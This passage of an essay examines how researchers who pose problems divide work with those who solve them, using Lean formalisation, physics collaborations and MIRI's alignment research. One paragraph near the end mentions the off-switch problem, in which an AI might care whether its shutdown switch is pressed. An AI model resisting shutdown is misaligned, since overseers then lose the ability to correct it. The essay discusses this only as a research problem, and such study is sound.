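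Scholze also learned more from the formalisation than whether his proof was correct. In a June 2021 progress report, he described a scare when the written argument turned out to have overlooked that a certain minimum might not be attained, though small changes fixed this. He had also not understood why his proof worked when he posed the challenge. He realised from watching the others formalise the geometry behind Gordan's lemma that the proof turns a problem about non-convex shapes over the real numbers into one about convex shapes over the whole numbers. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) quotes another passage from the report, in which Scholze said he had been unable to keep all the objects in his "RAM" while looking for the proof.

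The original proof used a complicated construction whose existence depends on advanced results from another field. To formalise the proof, the team listed only the properties it needed from this construction, and Commelin noticed that a much simpler, explicit object had all of them. The exact list made the substitution safe, but only someone working through the details would have found it. If Scholze had posted the theorem and returned only to learn whether it was correct, he might well have missed both discoveries.

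### Blueprints

A group can work on a proof in parallel if everyone knows exactly what each part must prove. Commelin and Topaz describe how Lean makes this possible. A contributor can state a lemma and write "sorry" in place of its proof. Others can then use the lemma immediately, while Lean tracks what still needs a proof. The missing proof could come from a specialist or, as *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes, from an AI system.

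The team could also state how Ext groups should behave, and build on those properties, before anyone had defined the groups in Lean. Partway through the project, they found they needed a more general version of Ext. Lean flagged every proof that the change broke, and proofs that used only the stated properties were unaffected. Building on stated properties greatly reduces the work of restating a problem, which had sometimes been extensive for seL4, but only when people have guessed correctly which properties will stay the same.

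A blueprint is a document that organises formal verification work for human readers. It breaks a proof into small definitions and lemmas, written in ordinary mathematical language, and links each one to its counterpart in Lean. Software by Patrick Massot maps which steps depend on which, so volunteers can see which ones are ready to work on.

The formalisation of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture shows how well this can go. The conjecture is about sets of strings of n zeros and ones, which are added digit by digit with 1 + 1 = 0. Let A be such a set, and let A + A be the set of all sums of two of its members. If A is {00, 01}, then A + A is again {00, 01}, because A is a subgroup, meaning that adding its members never leads outside it. The conjecture is that a set which grows only a little must be close to a subgroup. In November 2023 Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao proved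 that if A + A is at most K times as large as A, then

2K¹²

shifted copies of some subgroup, itself no larger than A, are enough to cover A.

Tao started a Lean project within days and wrote most of the blueprint in advance, largely from the paper. One result, a covering lemma, depended on nothing else in the project, so anyone could begin there. Most other steps used a measure of distance between random variables, but contributors could start some of them by assuming its basic properties. The group finished in about three weeks.

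On 19 November, Tao (2023) wrote that the method allowed a lot of "decoupling". Contributors could prove a lemma without fully understanding the whole argument, mathematicians could improve the blueprint without knowing Lean well, and Lean experts could choose good definitions without knowing the field. Eight days later, Tao (2023) added that writing and maintaining the blueprint was as important as the formalisation. He said that a larger project would have to do both in parallel and would need a sizeable group, with somewhat different skills, for the blueprint alone.

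In the cost model, a blueprint is a handoff that takes a lot of work to prepare but is worthwhile because many solvers share it. Its author must understand the proof well enough to divide it in the right places. Tao could do this because he had helped to find the proof, and the team knew before they started that the theorem was almost certainly true. A researcher with a vague worry about AI has no proof to divide. Blueprints will therefore be most useful late in conceptual work, once somebody has an argument that seems right and wants others to check or extend it.

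### Checking the statement

The final statement of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Lean accepted, looks much like the theorem on paper, but its symbols depend on several thousand definitions. Commelin and Topaz point out that malicious contributors could have defined Ext so that it was always zero, which would have made the theorem true but worthless. An honest mistake in the definition could have had a similar effect. Commelin raised the same danger in a 2022 talk, and *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023) observes that people must in the end infer what such a proof is about.

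No proof can show that a formal definition matches the idea in a mathematician's head, so the team supplied evidence instead. They collected short examples that readers could compare with what they already knew about each object. One shows that

Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) ≅ ℤ/n

where ℤ/n is the whole numbers modulo n. For n = 2 the right-hand side has two elements, so a definition that made Ext always zero would fail this test. Commelin and Topaz compare the method to recognising a duck by the way it looks, swims and quacks. Readers still have to exercise judgement, but only about the definitions, and they can leave the proof to the computer.

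The examples are convincing because mathematicians agreed long ago on how Ext should behave. Conceptual alignment research often lacks such agreed examples, and finding them is a large part of posing the problem. LaVictoire's group, for instance, had to defend its extra requirement with an analogy to a person with a cold.

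## Evidence from theoretical physics

Scholze and the people who checked his proof were all mathematicians. In theoretical physics, the person who poses a mathematical problem often belongs to a different profession from the person who solves it. Physicists have strong intuitions about how nature behaves, and many have little interest in proof. Mathematicians can supply the proof but may not know why a physicist wants it. The best-documented collaborations are famous ones, so they probably make the arrangement look more successful than it usually is.

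### Einstein and Grossmann

By 1912 Albert Einstein had concluded that gravity changes the speed of light, and that he would have to rethink how to measure distances in space and time. Newton's theory describes gravity with one number at each point. Einstein came to think that he needed ten, the coefficients g_ik in

ds² = Σ g_ik dx_i dx_k

which gives the distance ds between neighbouring points in space and time. He was looking for an equation that determined these coefficients from the matter present. He also wanted it to be generally covariant, meaning that it has the same form in every system of coordinates.

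That summer Einstein moved to Zurich, where his friend and former classmate Marcel Grossmann was a professor of mathematics. Another friend remembered him saying, "Grossmann, you have to help me, or else I'll go crazy!" Einstein recalled in 1955 that he had brought Grossmann the purely mathematical question of whether such equations existed. *Marcel Grossmann and his contribution to the general theory of relativity* (2013), which reconstructs the work largely from Einstein's notebook, suggests that this account is too brief. When the two began, it was not even clear what kind of mathematical object the coefficients were.

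Grossmann recognised them as a tensor, an array of numbers that changes by a fixed rule when the coordinates change. He found the calculus that Gregorio Ricci-Curbastro and Tullio Levi-Civita had published for such objects in 1901, and extended it. He also showed Einstein how to get a promising candidate for the left-hand side of the equation, now called the Ricci tensor, from earlier work by Bernhard Riemann. Its second derivatives are

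Σ_k (∂²g_im/∂x_k² + ∂²g_kk/∂x_i∂x_m − ∂²g_ik/∂x_k∂x_m − ∂²g_km/∂x_k∂x_i)

The equation had to reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. The term ∂²g_im/∂x_k² has the right form for this, but the other three do not. Einstein and Grossmann made them vanish by restricting the choice of coordinates. Einstein then looked for a physical reason for the restriction, but found that it conflicted with his picture of a weak, unchanging gravitational field, in which only the coefficient for time varies. He added a term to fix this, which in effect gave him the weak-field form of the correct equations of general relativity. He gave these equations up because they failed his other physical requirements. Grossmann showed him another way to remove the unwanted terms, but the two men could not make physical sense of the restrictions it needed either.

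In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory, Einstein signing the "physical part" and Grossmann the "mathematical part". Its field equations conserved energy and momentum but were not generally covariant. Einstein soon convinced himself that no generally covariant equations could determine the gravitational field uniquely, which made the defect look unavoidable. He defended the theory until the autumn of 1915, even against criticism from Levi-Civita. That November he went back to the second tensor Grossmann had shown him, and within weeks he had the correct equations.

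Einstein told the mathematician David Hilbert that finding generally covariant equations had been easy, and that the hard part was seeing that they generalised Newton's law. He had thought a weak gravitational field affected only time, but in the finished theory it also curves space. Grossmann had supplied the mathematics within months, but he could not supply this insight because the mistake was in the physics.

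Grossmann was probably in no position to question that picture. In 1920 he wrote that he could not judge the physical side of a relativity critic's theory, but could point to its mathematical error. His skill may even have prolonged Einstein's mistake, since in 1914 he helped derive the wrong equations from a general mathematical principle, which made them look better founded. Einstein and Grossmann had noticed early that other equations they considered conflicted with their physical requirements, as the cost model would predict for two people working so closely. But they rejected those equations when they should have rejected a requirement.

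### Counting curves

According to string theory, particles are tiny vibrating strings and space-time has ten dimensions, six of them curled up into a shape called a Calabi–Yau manifold. In the late 1980s physicists began to suspect that these shapes come in "mirror" pairs, which look quite different but lead to the same physics. Two students of the physicist Philip Candelas constructed thousands of these shapes, and when they plotted two numbers that describe each one, the graph looked symmetric.

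In 1991 Candelas, Xenia de la Ossa and two colleagues applied the idea to the quintic threefold, a six-dimensional shape given by an equation of the fifth degree. Geometers wanted to know how many curves of each degree it contains, counting only "rational" curves, which a single parameter can trace out. They knew that there were 2,875 of degree one, which are straight lines, and 609,250 of degree two. If n_d is the number of degree d, a quantity that physicists care about equals

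5 + Σ n_d · d³ · q^d / (1 − q^d)

where q depends on the size of the shape. Calculating this directly requires the numbers n_d. On the mirror shape, however, the matching quantity takes only a fairly ordinary calculation, which gives

5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³ + …

If mirror symmetry holds, the two expressions are equal. The coefficient of q² must be n_1 + 8n_2, so n_2 is (4,876,875 − 2,875)/8, or 609,250, as geometers already knew. The coefficient of q³ must be n_1 + 27n_3, so n_3 is 317,206,375.

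The Norwegian mathematicians Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme calculated n_3 by established methods, using several computers, and got a very different number than the quintic paper had. Candelas told the story in an interview with SMRI (2024), a mathematical research institute in Sydney. Geometers sided with the Norwegians, whose method they understood, and physicists sided with the quintic paper. The Norwegians turned out to have made an elementary mistake in one of their computer programs, and the numbers agreed once they corrected it. Candelas and de la Ossa learned of this in an email from the geometer Herb Clemens that read "Physics wins." Candelas did not explain how the Norwegians found the mistake, but the physicists' number had given them a strong reason to look for one. He remembered the disagreement lasting a year. Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians explore mirror link between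 two geometric worlds* (2018) dates the change of opinion to the months after physicists and mathematicians met in Berkeley in May 1991.

The physicists were useful here because they had their own way of reaching the answer. Someone who can only pose a question has to trust the solver's result or check the work line by line. The mathematicians' method was sound, but their program contained an error, which an unproved argument from physics exposed.

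The physicists had predicted the number of curves of every degree, which gave mathematicians a precise general statement to prove. *Adventures in algebraic geometry* (2024) reports that Alexander Givental proved it in 1996, and calls a later version, homological mirror symmetry, the most active area of the subject. What physicists learned is less certain, because a correct count of curves does not show that the world is made of strings. Rickles (2010), in *Mirror Symmetry and Other Miracles in Superstring Theory*, examines the argument that such mathematical successes are a reason to believe string theory. De la Ossa accepted that string theory may not be the "final" theory.

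### The positive mass theorem

In general relativity, one measures the total mass of an isolated system from its gravity far away. Physicists expected that if the energy density is nowhere negative, the total mass can't be negative either. This is not obvious, because gravity contributes negative energy.

*The Penrose Inequality* describes a special case that is easy to prove. Suppose that space differs from ordinary flat space only in that all lengths near each point are stretched by a factor u². Its curvature is then

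R = −8u⁻⁵Δu

where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u. Far from the system, u is close to 1 + m/(2r), where m is the total mass and r is the distance. If the energy density is never negative, neither is R, so Δu is never positive. Adding up Δu over all of space gives −2πm, so m cannot be negative.

Most spaces are not this simple. In 1979 the mathematicians Richard Schoen and Shing-Tung Yau proved the theorem using minimal surfaces, which resemble soap films in having the least possible area. In 1981 the physicist Edward Witten found a completely different proof using spinors, which physicists use to describe particles such as electrons. If ψ is a suitable field of spinors, the mass is proportional to

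∫ (|∇ψ|² + ¼R|ψ|²)

When R is nonnegative, both terms are too, so the mass is nonnegative. *Twenty Female Mathematicians* (2019) notes that this argument looks simpler than Schoen and Yau's proof but left some analysis to do. Others worked out those details.

The physicists' expectation was precise enough for Schoen and Yau to work on without them, unlike the problem that Einstein took to Grossmann. But if mathematicians had treated the problem as closed in 1979, they would have missed a second proof using spinors, an idea that came naturally only to a physicist. Schoen and Yau's method at first worked only up to dimension seven, because minimal surfaces can develop sharp points in higher dimensions. The spinor method works in any dimension, but only for spaces on which spinors can exist. *Positive mass theorem in extended supergravities* (2014) adds that the spinor method can sometimes show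 that the mass exceeds a definite positive amount. *The Hyperboloidal and Spacetime Positive Mass Theorem in All Dimensions* (2026) reports that Simon Brendle and Yipeng Wang have now extended Schoen and Yau's method to every dimension, for the case that Schoen and Yau first proved.

### The dispute over credit

In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Arthur Jaffe, a mathematical physicist at Harvard, and Frank Quinn, a mathematician at Virginia Tech, asked whether mathematics should formally divide its labour, as physics had between theorists and experimenters. They welcomed speculation but wanted authors to label it. An author without a complete proof would write "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show", and a major share of the credit would go to whoever later supplied the proof.

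Their best argument was about incentives. Mathematicians do not give credit for the same result twice. If someone sketches a proof and claims the theorem, anyone who completes the proof has merely filled in the details, whereas proving a conjecture counts as a discovery. A premature claim can therefore create a "dead area", in which nobody has much reason to do the hard remaining work. Jaffe had experienced something similar in 1973, when two Russian mathematicians announced a result that he and two colleagues had been trying to prove. When no proof had appeared two years later, the three resumed work and eventually found two proofs of their own. The Russians later withdrew their announcement.

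Richard Palais, the editor who invited replies, approached people named in the article and others he knew had firm opinions. In *Editor's column*, he warned readers not to treat the result as a referendum, so the number of critics means little.

In *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Atiyah argued that credit should depend on how much the idea and the proof each contributed. W. V. D. Hodge's proof of his theory of harmonic forms was faulty, and better analysts repaired it, but mathematicians still rightly honour Hodge. Atiyah also complained that Jaffe and Quinn had praised Schoen and Yau's proof of the positive mass theorem as respectable mathematical physics but left out Witten's.

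Albert Schwarz, a mathematical physicist who replied in the same collection, saw no reason why one person should have to both guess and prove. But he thought a single label for unproved claims was too crude. In 1987 he had guessed that a certain quantum field theory would produce the Jones polynomial, a formula for telling knots apart. A year later Witten supported the same claim with a brilliant, detailed argument that fell short of proof. Under Jaffe and Quinn's rule, both would count as conjectures. Schwarz also opposed fixing the shares of credit in advance, because a proof can be a hundred times harder than the original argument or no more than careful work for a student.

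Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics, raised the more basic objection that a label helps only if authors know their proof is incomplete. As far as he knew, the people in Jaffe and Quinn's cautionary tales had done their best to be correct. Labels might also let people publish a guess without trying hard to prove it, even though they are often the people most likely to find a proof.

The geometer William Thurston wrote the longest reply, *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Jaffe and Quinn had described his best-known theorem as a "roadblock" for many researchers, and *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that readers often forget he was defending his own mathematics. Thurston argued that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that dividing them into speculators and provers encourages people to count theorems instead.

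He supported this with two episodes from his career. As a young man he quickly proved major theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in the conventional style. Within a couple of years other people were leaving the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained. Later he conjectured that every three-dimensional space can be cut into pieces with standard geometries, and proved this for a large class of spaces. This time he concentrated on teaching his way of thinking and was slow to publish proofs. He sent his notes to about 1,200 people, and others found their own proofs and developed the subject further.

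The story of foliations is a serious problem for Jaffe and Quinn, because Thurston had published proper proofs and people left anyway. As in the areas Jaffe and Quinn describe as dead, one person seemed to have left too little for anyone else to gain. But Thurston was judging his own career. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that a mathematician of his power could learn informally what most people have to get from the published record, especially people who work far from the main centres or in a later generation. Thurston had also cited Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to show that experts can rightly accept a proof on its main ideas, but Jaffe and Quinn observed in December 1993 that the details were still inconclusive. The experts were right that the approach was sound, but they could not have known this for certain until Wiles and Taylor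 repaired the gap in the proof.

Einstein and Grossmann's 1913 paper showed who was responsible for each part, but this labelling did not settle the credit between them. In 1915 Einstein told the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that Grossmann had "contributed nothing of substance to the results". But the next year, in his main account of the finished theory, he thanked Grossmann for helping him search for the field equations. Problem-posers and solvers would do better to agree at the start on what each will get credit for, much as Commelin did with Scholze.

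### Trading zones

Physicists and mathematicians never agreed on what counts as a good enough argument, yet they cooperated on mirror symmetry. In *Material Culture, Theoretical Culture, and Delocalization*, the historian of science Peter Galison (2005) explains such cooperation by comparing it to trade between peoples who speak different languages. Traders may start with a jargon of a few shared words. This can develop into a pidgin, with enough grammar for more complicated exchanges, and sometimes into a creole, which people can grow up speaking. Galison calls the places where scientific groups meet in this way "trading zones". Each group keeps its own standards, and the groups need to agree only on the limited matters they exchange.

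Physicists derived the number 317,206,375 from a correction to the strength of an interaction between particles, while to geometers it was a count of curves. It suited this kind of exchange because the two groups could compare answers without first settling whether the physicists' integrals were properly defined. Conceptual alignment researchers rarely have a number like this to compare, because two groups who mean different things by "deception" may never produce results that visibly conflict.

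Harder exchanges required people who understood both fields. Candelas recalled a seminar at CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the geometer Victor Batyrev spoke and apparently nobody in the audience understood. Sheldon Katz, the mathematician who had counted the degree-two curves, later explained the work in terms that physicists could follow, and it changed the direction of Candelas and de la Ossa's research for years. Mathematicians also need translators between their own specialties. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston found that he could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts, the analysts understood quickly and the topologists needed the long explanation.

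Reyes Galindo argues in a paper on how knowledge passes between the subcultures of physics that trust matters too. People who can't check an argument have to decide whom to trust, and in 1991 the geometers trusted the colleagues they knew, who were wrong. Some mathematicians then would talk to Candelas and de la Ossa only with the office door closed, for fear of harming their careers. De la Ossa said that Oxford now gets students who take degrees in both mathematics and physics.

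## How alignment teams have worked and whom they hire

Physicists could take their questions to geometers who already studied the relevant shapes, but MIRI had no such neighbouring profession, and its leaders did not expect anyone else to take up its problems. So in the years after 2012, its researchers mostly posed and solved problems within the same small group. The work behind two of their results is well documented, and outsiders later questioned whether the problems had been worth solving.

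### The Löbian obstacle

The first result came from a concern about AI systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose an AI will replace itself with a successor only if it can prove that everything the successor does will be safe. The successor will take an action only if it has proved the action safe. The AI must therefore prove that whatever the successor proves is true.

Löb's theorem, which makes two FairBots cooperate, also limits what a system can prove about itself. If a system could prove □φ → φ (if φ is provable, then φ is true) for every statement φ, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every φ, including 0 = 1. So no consistent system of this kind can prove that everything it proves is true. It can prove this only about weaker systems. An AI that worked this way could trust only successors that reasoned with less mathematics, so each generation would be weaker than the last. MIRI called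 this the Löbian obstacle.

MIRI lists four people who worked on the problem from 11 to 18 November 2012: its own researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. Logicians have known since Alfred Tarski's work in the 1930s that a consistent mathematical system cannot define truth for its own statements. Christiano arrived with the idea that such a system might still be able to describe the probabilities it gives them.

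In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalled that the group spent the week proving that "version after version" of the idea could not work, or would not give an AI that could modify itself. A day after the workshop was due to end, they had a version that looked as if it might work.

Let P(φ) be the probability that the system gives to φ, and let P('φ') be the system's own name for that number. The group's reflection principle is

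if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

Under the reflection principle, the system is certain of its own probabilities to any precision short of exact. The sentence "You give this sentence a probability below 30%" shows why exact certainty would fail. If the system gave it 20%, it would be certain that the sentence was true and would have to give it 100%. If it gave 40%, it would be certain that the sentence was false and would have to give it 0%. That leaves 30%, but if the system were certain of that exact figure, it would conclude that the sentence was false and would again have to give it 0%. Under the principle, it is certain only that the figure is extremely close to 30%, so it can consistently give a 30% chance that the figure is slightly below 30%.

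A standard theorem shows that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but not how to compute one. The group also had not worked out how a self-modifying AI would use it, and Yudkowsky wrote that the Löbian obstacle remained unresolved.

Readers of the draft found other difficulties. One noticed that the main theorem was trivial as stated. The proof established a stronger claim, so the group only had to correct the wording. Another reader tried the principle on a simple decision. Option A yields 10 unless a certain sentence is true, and the agent gives that sentence a 10% probability. Option B yields 5. Option A is worth 9 on average, yet an agent can obey the principle and still choose B. This can happen because the agent is almost certain that it won't choose A, and the principle hardly limits what it may believe about such an unlikely case. A third reader had met similar problems and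 concluded that the principle was too weak for this use.

The workshop shows how quickly a joint group can discard bad ideas. Its members wanted something that a self-modifying AI could use, so they could reject a version that was mathematically sound but wouldn't help such an AI. Without that aim, Yudkowsky thought, the week would have produced only "another batch of impossibility results". Each failure that week counted against one of Christiano's proposed solutions, but none tested whether a real AI would ever meet the Löbian obstacle.

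### Logical induction

Logical induction is a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or disproved. Standard probability theory does not allow this uncertainty, because any claim that follows from the axioms must have probability 1, even if the shortest proof would take a thousand years to find. Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors published the method in 2016.

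Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* dates most of the steps. In December 2013 Garrabrant described a proposal to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at a local meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem, and he had a better proposal. Together they tried to prove a conjecture about Garrabrant's proposal, then realised the proposal was bad and gave it up.

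After visiting MIRI in August 2014, Garrabrant set a new goal, the Benford test. Some sequences of mathematical facts, such as the first digits of certain enormous numbers, look random to anyone without the time to work them out. According to Benford's law, about 30% of these digits should be 1. A method passes the test if the probabilities it assigns settle on the right frequency for every sequence of this kind. Garrabrant and a small group in Los Angeles failed repeatedly for six months before he found an ugly algorithm that passed.

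In May 2015 Garrabrant, by then working for MIRI, noticed that the algorithm's probability for a single claim might never settle. Demski's method did settle on a consistent set of probabilities, a property called limit coherence, but it did not pass the Benford test. The new goal was an algorithm that did both. That July Garrabrant defined an intermediate goal but could not reach it. A couple of months later Benja Fallenstein, a colleague at MIRI, showed that a modified version of Demski's method reached it. In December Garrabrant made the Benford test harder, so that his own algorithm failed it. The algorithm that passed the harder test used a lemma that another colleague, Jessica Taylor, had proved for a different purpose.

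Garrabrant had the main insight on a walk to work in February 2016. The probabilities can be treated as prices in a betting market, where a share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true. Both goals then follow from the single requirement that no gambler who starts with a finite sum can win an unlimited amount.

Suppose claim A implies claim B, but the market prices A at 60 cents and B at 50 cents. A gambler can sell a share in A and buy one in B, keeping 10 cents. If A turns out to be true, so does B, and the two payments cancel. If A is false, the gambler owes nothing and may still collect on B. The gambler can repeat this without limit as long as the prices stay inconsistent. If the market keeps charging 50 cents for "the first digit is 1" when only 30% of the first digits are 1, a gambler who always sells will gain an average of 20 cents a share. A market that no gambler can exploit in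 these ways must therefore have prices that fit both the logic and the frequencies.

Garrabrant told the office, and Taylor pointed out that it would help to consider only gamblers whose bets change smoothly with the prices. By the end of the day, the two had shown that a market safe from all such gamblers exists and meets both goals. The group spent the next six months tidying the theory, but the first algorithm they found already had nearly all the properties in the final paper.

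Between August 2014 and February 2016, Garrabrant set a new or stricter goal at least five times. Under the cost model, so many restatements favour a joint arrangement, and the final one made the solution almost immediate. An outside specialist given the Benford test in 2014 might well have returned the ugly algorithm and considered the job done. Garrabrant did have help from two close colleagues, who could hear about a new goal as soon as he set it. Fallenstein reached a goal that Garrabrant had only stated, and Taylor supplied a lemma and a decisive suggestion. Garrabrant wrote his account after the project had succeeded, and we have no comparable record of MIRI projects that failed, so we cannot tell from his account how often this way of working succeeds.

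### Doubts about the problems

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, discussed MIRI's strategy with three sympathetic critics (MIRI, 2014). They were Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist at Stanford who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Steinhardt raised three disagreements at the start of the transcript, which MIRI (2014) also published. He did not think AI researchers generally accepted that reflection, an AI's reasoning about itself, was an important problem. He doubted that safety had to be built into an AI from the beginning. When Muehlhauser said that technical work attracted the most intelligent people, Steinhardt replied that people have different skills and that he was not sure mathematicians had the best ones for this work.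 Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for a team that Yudkowsky had trained personally. He thought it needed to become a field like string theory, with many brilliant academics, and that MIRI should be talking more to people who actually worked on AI.

Late in the conversation, Yudkowsky said that he had never considered the Löbian obstacle a big obstacle to AI, and that a future theory of AI might avoid it altogether. He valued it because it was "crisp and mathy, and people can work on it", and because it was extremely hard to find any part of the larger problem that other people could work on. Steinhardt had heard him say several times that it was not a big obstacle, but had thought he meant that it was a small obstacle MIRI still had to overcome, rather than possibly no obstacle at all. Yudkowsky was puzzled that this point was so hard to communicate.

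Steinhardt misunderstood the purpose of the problem despite being listed by MIRI as a participant in its April 2013 workshop on the same subject, so a stranger who had only the formal statement would have had little chance of understanding it. Yudkowsky's explanation also shows a risk in preparing problems for other people. The easiest problems to hand over are precise and self-contained, but they may not be the most important. Choosing such a problem is reasonable if working on it teaches researchers something about the larger question. Yudkowsky hoped it would, but accepted that the work might reveal nothing about how reflection works.

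Soon afterwards, in an online discussion, Steinhardt complained that MIRI had oversold the 2012 result and had not thought concretely enough about the problem. He said that people predict their own behaviour reasonably well without running into the Löbian obstacle, and that he had seen no argument that AI would be different. He also said that engineers routinely prove facts about programs, although no method can do this for every possible program, and that an AI could choose to make only changes that were easy to check. He thought researchers should know the existing literature or have experience with concrete cases, preferably both, before inventing a new branch of logic.

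Christiano agreed that Muehlhauser had overstated the result's significance. But he thought something was left to understand, because no formal theory captured reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". A defender of MIRI's approach added that Steinhardt had misunderstood the difficulty, since MIRI had started with the same proposal he made, to demand a proof of safety with every change, and it had failed because of Löb's theorem. Ordinary human reasoning might also be too unreliable for an AI that changed itself billions of times. Even if each change had only a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the AI's goals, a billion changes would cause about a thousand errors.

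Both sides accepted the theorem but disagreed about what future AI systems would be like, so checking the mathematics could not settle the matter. According to notes MIRI (2014) published of a January 2014 conversation, Steinhardt thought differences of culture and communication were perhaps a bigger barrier between MIRI and other researchers than the number of steps in MIRI's argument. To interest these researchers, he would have started with the harm badly engineered systems cause. Muehlhauser had drafted something similar about "trustworthy autonomous programs", but said the framing did not excite some people.

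### The outside reviews

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned the most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's research. It asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, most of them on uncertainty about mathematical claims. Four of the results were written up as papers, and two of four technical advisers and one or two outside experts read each paper in detail. Of the eight outside experts, seven were computer science professors and one was a graduate student. Only Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Daniel Dewey reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential.

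Open Philanthropy asked two questions, which correspond closely to solving problems and posing them. The first was how much progress MIRI had made on its own agenda. Reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the notable exception of one paper on a theorem prover that can reason about its own logic. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers thought a student with a supervisor would have been substantially more productive.

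The second question was whether the agenda mattered. The advisers generally did not think that solving its problems would be crucial for reducing the risks from AI. They agreed strongly that solving them was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came from deep learning within 20 years. This objection looks stronger now than it did in 2016, because the most capable AI systems are products of deep learning.

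Open Philanthropy published many of the comments in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as MIRI's director, answered them one by one in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). The table sorts five of the objections by whether they concern the solution or the problem.

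| Objection | Concerns | Reply by Soares |
|---|---|---|
| An important lemma has gaps in its proof | Solution | The proof was lax, and Taylor has published clarifications |
| A standard forecasting method might do just as well | Solution | The paper contains an example on which that method fails |
| The algorithm would take exponential time | Problem | The aim is an ideal theory of reasoning, so any computable method is progress |
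| Behaviour in the infinite limit says little about whether a real system behaves reasonably | Problem | The research community is already well placed to study real systems |
| Real AI systems will use rules of thumb instead of proofs | Problem | A rule of thumb that approximates something unworkable will probably fail too |

The objections about solutions had definite answers. One was largely right, and the other overlooked an example in the paper. The objections about problems mostly came from disagreements that neither side could resolve quickly. Soares thought it would be very hard to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. He admitted that explaining the reasons behind "inchoate mathematical intuitions" had proved really difficult. These reasons were what von Hippel calls sticky information,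 hard to transfer even to people trying to understand them. Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for MIRI's agenda, but they found none that both captured MIRI's views well and seemed persuasive to them.

Before the reviews, Soares had predicted that experts would find most of the papers mediocre, and he agreed that two of them were not very interesting on their own. One gave a method that respected the logical relations between claims, and the other gave a method that learned from patterns and frequencies. MIRI found it interesting that the simple ways of doing these two things were incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. A reviewer assessing either paper separately could hardly have seen this.

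Outsiders could recognise a strong solution once they saw one. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It later gave $3.75 million over three years, largely because a highly regarded machine learning researcher had reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction very positively. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, although it now saw a better case that the work might turn out to be extremely valuable. The result therefore removed much of the doubt about whether MIRI could solve hard problems, but less of the doubt about whether it had chosen the right ones.

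In 2017, Dewey agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to predict or fix a fault in an AI system. He gave roughly a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build safe AI if there was little other alignment research, and about 10% once he allowed for other approaches.

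Dewey also saw the agenda's limited support among AI researchers as a point against it, but outsiders' lack of interest is uncertain evidence. He was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He thought these were less likely to explain the AI researchers' lack of support, because the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and had been impressed by some of them.

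The assessments were also less independent than the number of reviewers suggests. Two of the four advisers, Steinhardt and Amodei, had criticised MIRI in 2013. A third, Christiano, had worked with MIRI and tended to be the most optimistic about its research. Open Philanthropy suggested this might be because he had thought about the alignment problem longest and understood it better, but it could equally be because he had helped to choose the problems.

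Yudkowsky defended a different standard of success in an email that Soares reproduces. He thought most of the benefit of MIRI's work came from stating problems crisply enough for people to see that they were open. His example was an AI with an off switch. People used to joke that it might be dangerous to be the person holding the switch. Then Stuart Armstrong proposed "utility indifference", a way to design an AI that would not care whether anyone pressed the switch. The proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky considered it progress because students could now see what they had to fix. By this standard, the 2012 workshop's failure to overcome the Löbian obstacle matters less than whether the obstacle was worth pointing out. The critics were least convinced on that question.

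### Connectors, iterators and amplifiers

MIRI's critics wanted it to involve people with different skills. Employers' hiring plans are a rough guide to which skills alignment organisations now think they lack. The training programme MATS pairs new researchers with experienced mentors for ten weeks. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff interviewed 31 senior people in AI safety, including researchers, heads of organisations and funders. yams, Jones and colleagues, one of whom writes under that pseudonym, sorted researchers into three types:

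- *Connectors* think conceptually and link theory to experiments on current systems. The examples include Christiano.
- *Iterators* run experiments quickly and learn from the results.
- *Amplifiers* know enough to do research but are best at managing people and projects.

Connectors are the closest of the three to problem-posers, but most can also design and run experiments. Experienced iterators often choose their own next experiment, so they pose problems too. Christiano's career also shows that the types are only approximate, since he came to the 2012 workshop with a proposed solution to a problem others had been describing.

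| Where | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
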